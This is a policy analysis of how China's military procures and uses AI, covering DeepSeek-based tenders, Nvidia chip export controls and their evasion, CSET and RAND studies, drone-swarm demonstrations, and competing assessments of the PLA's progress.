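Since 2020, military buyers have begun asking for general-purpose language models by name. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, lets anyone download the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how a model responds. A contractor can install a model on a closed military network, connect it to a unit's documents and build an interface for officers. The PLA pays the contractor, and DeepSeek need not sign a contract or even know about the work.

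*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identified dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These were a very small share of the notices on the PLA's platform, which carries about 25,000 a day. Reuters counted about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations in 2025, according to Taiwan News (2025). The two counts cover different sets of documents, and Reuters could not verify all of the tenders seen by the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung and Lau's organisation.

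Some requests were for office work, and others were closer to combat. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes a PLA unit that wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and comparing images. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek to help it command groups of unmanned vehicles. The paper also describes requests involving models from Alibaba and iFlytek, so the practice extends beyond DeepSeek, its best-known example.

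Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau identified. Shanxi 100 Trust, which won one of the largest, is cleared for classified projects and uses mainly Huawei processors and AI chips. PLA researchers value DeepSeek partly because it can run on such hardware, which reduces their dependence on foreign suppliers. But experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered one model too large for small autonomous vehicles and warned that another sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other evaluators complained about unpredictable delays and small test samples.

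In February 2026 the PLA banned 100 Trust from military procurement for a year because it had submitted false bidding documents. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026) argues that small firms' speed helps them win military contracts but also tempts them to exaggerate what they can do. The 100 Trust case shows why a contract award is poor evidence of a working product, though one case cannot show how common such abuses are. The leadership was worried enough about them to demand tighter supervision of major projects at its July 2026 Politburo session.

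### The search for Nvidia chips

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen H100s, powerful AI chips that the American company Nvidia needs a licence to sell to China. The laboratory wanted to use DeepSeek and Alibaba models in research on how objects appear on radar-type and infrared sensors. The larger model had 70 billion parameters, and two H100s can hold a model that size in memory. Sixteen would be ample for running it and for some retraining, but leading labs use thousands of chips to train a new model.

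This was one of hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware that McFaul and Bresnick found from 2023 to 2026. In another, from July 2024, a PLA unit asked to rent time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Renting lets a buyer use restricted chips without importing or owning them.

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) traces a network of 374 organisations through more than 3,800 military and government procurement records. Costello works for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Buyers increasingly relied on intermediaries, shell companies and rented computing, and some records disguised American chips inside "domestic" servers. *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, published by The Wire China, counts 540 requests by PLA units and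 academies for specific chip models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for the A100 or A800. Some of these requests predate the main US controls, imposed in October 2022, and they do not prove that the chips were delivered.

The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip export policy this year. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and similar chips, and began reviewing them case by case, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that exporters must confirm that no banned user will get access, even remotely. In May, BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences, according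 to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

A rule on remote access took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or several other countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

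The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The rule therefore targets companies that rent enough computing power to train or serve large models. A military laboratory that rented sixteen chips through a Chinese company might fall far below the threshold, though other American rules restrict sales to military users.

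### Do export controls slow the PLA?

McFaul and Bresnick argue that export controls hinder the PLA's use of AI, mainly through their effect on civilian companies. The PLA adopts models from commercial labs, many of which trained them on American-designed chips. If the controls delay the next DeepSeek model, they also delay the military tools that contractors would build with it. Costello found that the controls also caused friction and shortages for the PLA itself, although they did not stop its buying.

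Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed, saying that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk and does not need them. Nvidia also said in a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post (2025) that small quantities of second-hand products were not a security concern. The company profits from selling chips to China, and the procurement records show that some PLA buyers want them. But many of the requests McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, which gives some support to Huang's point about security.

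Sun objects instead that the controls strengthen the suppliers Washington most wants to weaken. Companies that cannot easily buy Nvidia chips turn to Huawei, become more dependent on hardware the state favours, and have more reason to prove their loyalty by taking military work. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips. Reuters could not confirm Cheung's claim that the PLA was using more contractors who rely only on domestic hardware. Beijing had begun promoting domestic computing before the 2022 controls, so some of this shift would probably have happened anyway.

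Other evidence suggests that the controls have limited effect. Datenna saw no significant fall in PLA-linked purchases of AI chips after 2022, but it counted many types of chip that the rules may not cover. CSET concluded in September 2026 that large-scale smuggling undermines the controls. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) found that Chinese labs' practice of publishing their models had helped them stay close to the frontier despite a shortage of computing power.

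These findings are compatible with controls both slowing China's labs and helping Huawei. The size of each effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how good Chinese models or Huawei's chips would have been without the controls. The case that controls slow the PLA is strongest for future models, which need a great deal of computing power to train. It is much weaker for models that are already public, since the PLA can keep copies and run them on a few dozen chips. The military benefit of a delay also depends on how quickly the PLA can put a new model to use. If a unit takes two years to buy, connect and test a model, that may matter more than getting it six months late.

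## What is known about actual use

It is hard to find out how quickly the PLA puts a new AI model to use, because most public evidence about a project ends before any unit has the finished software. For example, a published request for a program that can pick out a destroyer among hundreds of dots on a screen shows only that a missile brigade wants one. A prototype shows that engineers built something, and a public demonstration shows that it worked at least once, under conditions the organisers chose. Use in an exercise shows that soldiers have at least tried the program. Fielding means that ordinary units have it, with trained operators and people to repair it. Only combat shows whether it works against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979.

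### What the PLA has asked for

Probasco and colleagues at CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected them from a larger set of procurement documents with the same method CSET had used for award notices. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini translated each request into English and extracted the main details. The researchers read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the original Chinese.

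The study concentrates on command, sensing, communications, cyber operations and targeting, and leaves most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites to later papers. It does not count requests by type, because many were too vague to classify or covered several tasks, so readers cannot tell how many submarine-detection tools, for example, the PLA asked for. The requests are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so anyone outside CSET who wants to check a quotation has to ask CSET.

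Some of the decision support systems would forecast unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. Others have more direct battlefield uses. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another wanted a "collaborative tactical cloud" to link reconnaissance with fire support.

Many requests involved data fusion, which combines reports from different sensors into one picture. Most targeting requests were for finding, locating and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. The PLA was thus seeking to buy systems mainly for the early steps of the kill chain, which RAND's researchers also thought best suited to existing AI.

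At sea, the PLA wanted to follow ships by matching data from several sensors, recognise submarines from sonar, and predict underwater temperature and salinity. Sound bends as it passes between warm and cold layers of water, and a submarine can hide below such a layer, so predicting the layers helps a navy judge where its sonar will fail. Civilian scientists want the same data, but Probasco and colleagues assumed a military purpose because the PLA was the buyer.

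The evidence on space is weaker. Several requests were for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit or orientation, but they were short, and ordinary orbital mechanics might satisfy them. In addition, the Chinese word 目标 can mean either "target" or simply "object".

The deepfake requests were much more explicit. One described a library of fake samples built from public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, with tools to replace faces and generate scenes with speech. Another was for portable deepfake systems to use in Tibet. The PLA also wanted software to detect deepfakes.

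One surveillance request listed more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Other buyers wanted tools to recognise masked faces or search phones for signs of gambling, and some of this monitoring may be aimed at the PLA's own personnel. Chinese companies already sell good facial recognition, so suppliers could probably meet these requests more easily than requests for tools to predict political crises.

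Most of the requests had fairly small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues see this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and expects little from any one project. That is plausible, but a short deadline could also mean that the buyer wanted an existing product with minor changes. Many requests also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which is odd if the buyer was looking for new ideas.

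Probasco and colleagues did not try to measure adoption. They wrote that the requests "do not reveal whether the proposals produced workable solutions that were adopted", and they had no information on how well any system performed. Since the last requests date from December 2024, most contractors with six-month deadlines should have delivered or failed by the end of 2025. A record of how those projects turned out would be more useful for understanding adoption than many more requests.

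### Results in logistics and training

Wang and colleagues at RAND searched PLA journals and the news media for reported results of the military's use of AI. They found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage logistics information, and numerous articles on AI in education and simulated training. News coverage also described AI and drones in search and patrol work. They found only conceptual discussion of faster OODA loops and "multiagent collaboration", in which machines such as drones divide a task among themselves, with no evidence of "concrete applications or publicized outcomes" for either.

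This is probably partly because mistakes in logistics are easier to spot. But secrecy could produce the same pattern, since a unit can publicize its warehouse without telling an enemy how it chooses targets. The successes may also be exaggerated, since Wang and colleagues warn that official media promote the Party's positions and may leave out weaknesses. Their main review ended in July 2025.

They count some organisational changes among the PLA's early achievements. In April 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force to build and run its networks, and in June 2025 it announced a university under that force, with majors that include big data and "intelligent vision". Both cost far more than a newspaper article, so they are good evidence of commitment. The university's first students will not reach the units for some years.

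### Swarms and parades

On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV described a drone test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Asia Society (2026) reports that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. NDTV said the drones divide tasks among themselves using autonomous algorithms. According to DroneXL (2026), each drone could switch between reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles, and a university researcher, Xiang Xiaojia, said the drones could plan their own routes when jammed.

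These accounts all go back to a military university describing its own work on state television, so they do not confirm one another. DroneXL traced the story to NDTV, which had drawn on the *South China Morning Post*'s coverage of the CCTV programme.

The number of drones is also a poor measure of military capability. Civilian light shows fly thousands of drones from one control station, with each drone following a preprogrammed path. A military swarm has to reassign tasks after losing a third of its drones, while an enemy jams it in ways its designers did not rehearse. The January report is good evidence of a prototype and a developer's demonstration. This goes beyond the conceptual discussion that Wang and colleagues found, but it does not show that an ordinary brigade has the system.

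Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports a similar claim by China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state-owned military supplier, that one person can control its swarm of 96 drones. The company's engineers said on video that the drones could finish a mission together "even with zero signal". Both claims come from the supplier, and the PLA is a likely customer.

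The government announced beforehand that "unmanned intelligent" forces would take part in the military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, *People's Daily* named three ways the parade would feature intelligentization: unmanned combat systems, simulations to rehearse the parade, and AI to register and monitor equipment. Only the unmanned systems had much to do with fighting. A parade shows that the hardware exists and that the PLA wants people to see it, but not whether a drone can choose its own route or needs a pilot.

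### Exercises since mid-2026

The PLA has publicised a lot of drone training in the past six months. In August, China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) showed soldiers working alongside robot dogs and small drones. Chinese troops then took part in Russia's Center-2026 exercise, which ended in early October. State television reported that drone "swarms" there gave ground combat groups precise information on targets (Li, 2026, *Chinese PLA completes Russia’s Center-2026 exercise with 99A tanks, unmanned systems*). Of the recent reports, this one comes closest to describing a working kill chain, but the description would fit drones flown individually by people radioing coordinates as well as it would fit an autonomous swarm.

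On 27 November Chinese troops arrived in Brunei for a multinational peacekeeping exercise. China Military Online's *Chinese participating troops arrive in Brunei for Exercise Aman Damai Shared Future* (2026) says that participants will use unmanned equipment to explore "intelligent peacekeeping training". Only 80 Chinese personnel are taking part, and peacekeeping differs greatly from a war over Taiwan.

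The PLA is also preparing to defend against enemy drones. ISW, an American research group that follows the Chinese and Russian militaries, cites a report in *The Economist* that PLA soldiers trained in unmanned warfare at a Russian military complex near Volgograd. That report relied on anonymous sources familiar with European intelligence. There is better evidence of air defence training, as CCTV footage from July shows units practising against slow, low-flying targets. By November several brigades were testing counter-drone measures, but analysts in The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) warned that duplicated work could slow progress.

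*Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA has turned lessons from Ukraine into training, purchases, hardware and changes to its forces. Together with the exercises, its findings are fairly strong evidence that ordinary soldiers now practise with unmanned equipment. How much AI the equipment contains is much less certain. Wang and colleagues note that people still flew most drones in Ukraine by hand.

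### Language models

Most of the newer evidence on language models, like the tenders for DeepSeek-based systems that Reuters counted in 2025, consists of requests. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models that cites several PLA procurement notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes these notices. In October 2024 a PLA buyer sought models from Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, for an office network. In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, and called for it to support "intelligent attack".

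These three or four notices are too few to establish a steady move from office use to command use. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. From this the committees inferred, with moderate confidence, that Zhipu and the unit have a line of contact, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

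Earlier-stage work also continues. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers have used American models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. This is evidence of research, which may lead to better prototypes.

### The case that the PLA is advancing fast

Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA is matching its statements about intelligentized warfare with purchases in every domain of war, and that its short deadlines could help it learn quickly. They add that American companies' lead in frontier models does not guarantee that the US military will use AI better. A force that buys a hundred cheap prototypes and keeps the ten that work may well overtake one that spends five years specifying a single system, but the PLA would need honest testing to tell which prototypes work.

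The Pentagon's latest annual report on the PLA, released on 23 December 2025, covers the force as a whole. According to Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026), it concludes that China is still progressing towards its 2027 goal and the capabilities it wants against Taiwan, despite the purges. It also found that in 2024 the PLA "tested essential components" of its options for invading Taiwan. In these exercises, the PLA practised striking targets at sea and on land, hitting US forces in the Pacific and blocking access to ports (Breaking Defense, 2025).

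All this is good evidence that the PLA practises seriously, but little of it concerns AI. The Pentagon's sentence on intelligentized warfare, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, describes what China "believes" the next military revolution will be. Although released later, the report covers events only up to the start of 2025, according to the Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* (2026).

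The best recent argument for rapid progress comes from civilian AI development. The House committees cite a September 2026 finding by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It performed comparably to an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The PLA, like anyone else, can download such a model. Cyberattacks suit AI especially well because a program can immediately check whether an attack worked, which nobody can do with a war plan.

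### The case for doubt

In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) concluded that outsiders lack the reliable information needed to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI. Nouwens identified current uses in areas such as unmanned systems. PLA researchers regard AI-enabled command, or a "command brain", as the next development, though Nouwens considered it distant. The obstacles include unreliable models, political risk, and shortages of trustworthy data and skilled people.

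Nouwens also suggested that progress in civilian decision-making software could indicate how soon a military version might follow. Civilian AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so by that measure a military version is probably closer, though the PLA still lacks combat data.

Other doubts concern the force that would use the software. In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) drew partly on interviews with military operators from the United States, Taiwan, India and other countries that deal with the PLA. They found that the PLA could struggle in wartime with dynamic targeting (quickly finding and striking targets not planned in advance), which is the problem the order-dispatch model is meant to solve. They also expect difficulties in joint operations and think that splitting command between a military officer and a political commissar could slow decisions.

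They describe corruption as endemic and say it might lead to falsified training certificates, maintenance books and evaluation reports. This would be particularly bad for AI. If a unit records broken trucks as working, its logistics software will schedule trucks that cannot move, and the PLA reports some of its clearest success in logistics. False test reports would also make it harder to tell good prototypes from bad ones.

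The purges prompted by corruption and political distrust have created new problems. Lim noted in August 2026 that the post of chief of the Joint Staff Department, which handles operational planning, was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. Inexperience makes this worse. China "performed relatively poorly" in the war with Vietnam, according to a passage from *Peace Disease* quoted in *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026).

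Jones and colleagues chose to examine the PLA's weaknesses because they thought other analysts focused too much on its strengths. Their study is therefore not a balanced estimate, and they do not present it as one. They also say that every military, including the American one, would face serious problems in a war with a major power.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement is about emphasis. Jones and colleagues accept that China has improved its capabilities "almost across the board", and the Pentagon accepts that the purges are extensive. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson 2025) lists removals of generals and admirals, some not previously public, among the Pentagon report's main revelations. The Pentagon mostly assesses whether the PLA can do more than it could a year ago, while Jones and colleagues assess how well it would fight.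 These views are compatible, since a force can improve every year and still perform badly in its first battle. No one cited here claims to know how much AI the PLA has adopted, since CSET, RAND and Nouwens all say that public sources cannot settle the question.

Assessments differ on how the purges have affected the PLA. The Pentagon judged that progress was continuing, but it published that judgement a month before China's defence ministry announced the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Jones and colleagues wrote afterwards, and think the loss of commanders would probably make the PLA less effective in combat. Their assessment deserves more weight on this point because it is later, though they could not observe the effect directly either.

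It is also unknown whether any operational headquarters already relies on AI to choose between courses of action. Wang and colleagues suggest watching exercises, new unmanned systems, outside contracts and the posting of officers to civilian projects. Repeat orders would be especially useful evidence. If several brigades bought the same decision support system, paid for its maintenance and trained officers to use it, the system would almost certainly be in use. A single request with a six-month deadline is not enough to show that a system is in use, even if the request is ambitiously worded.
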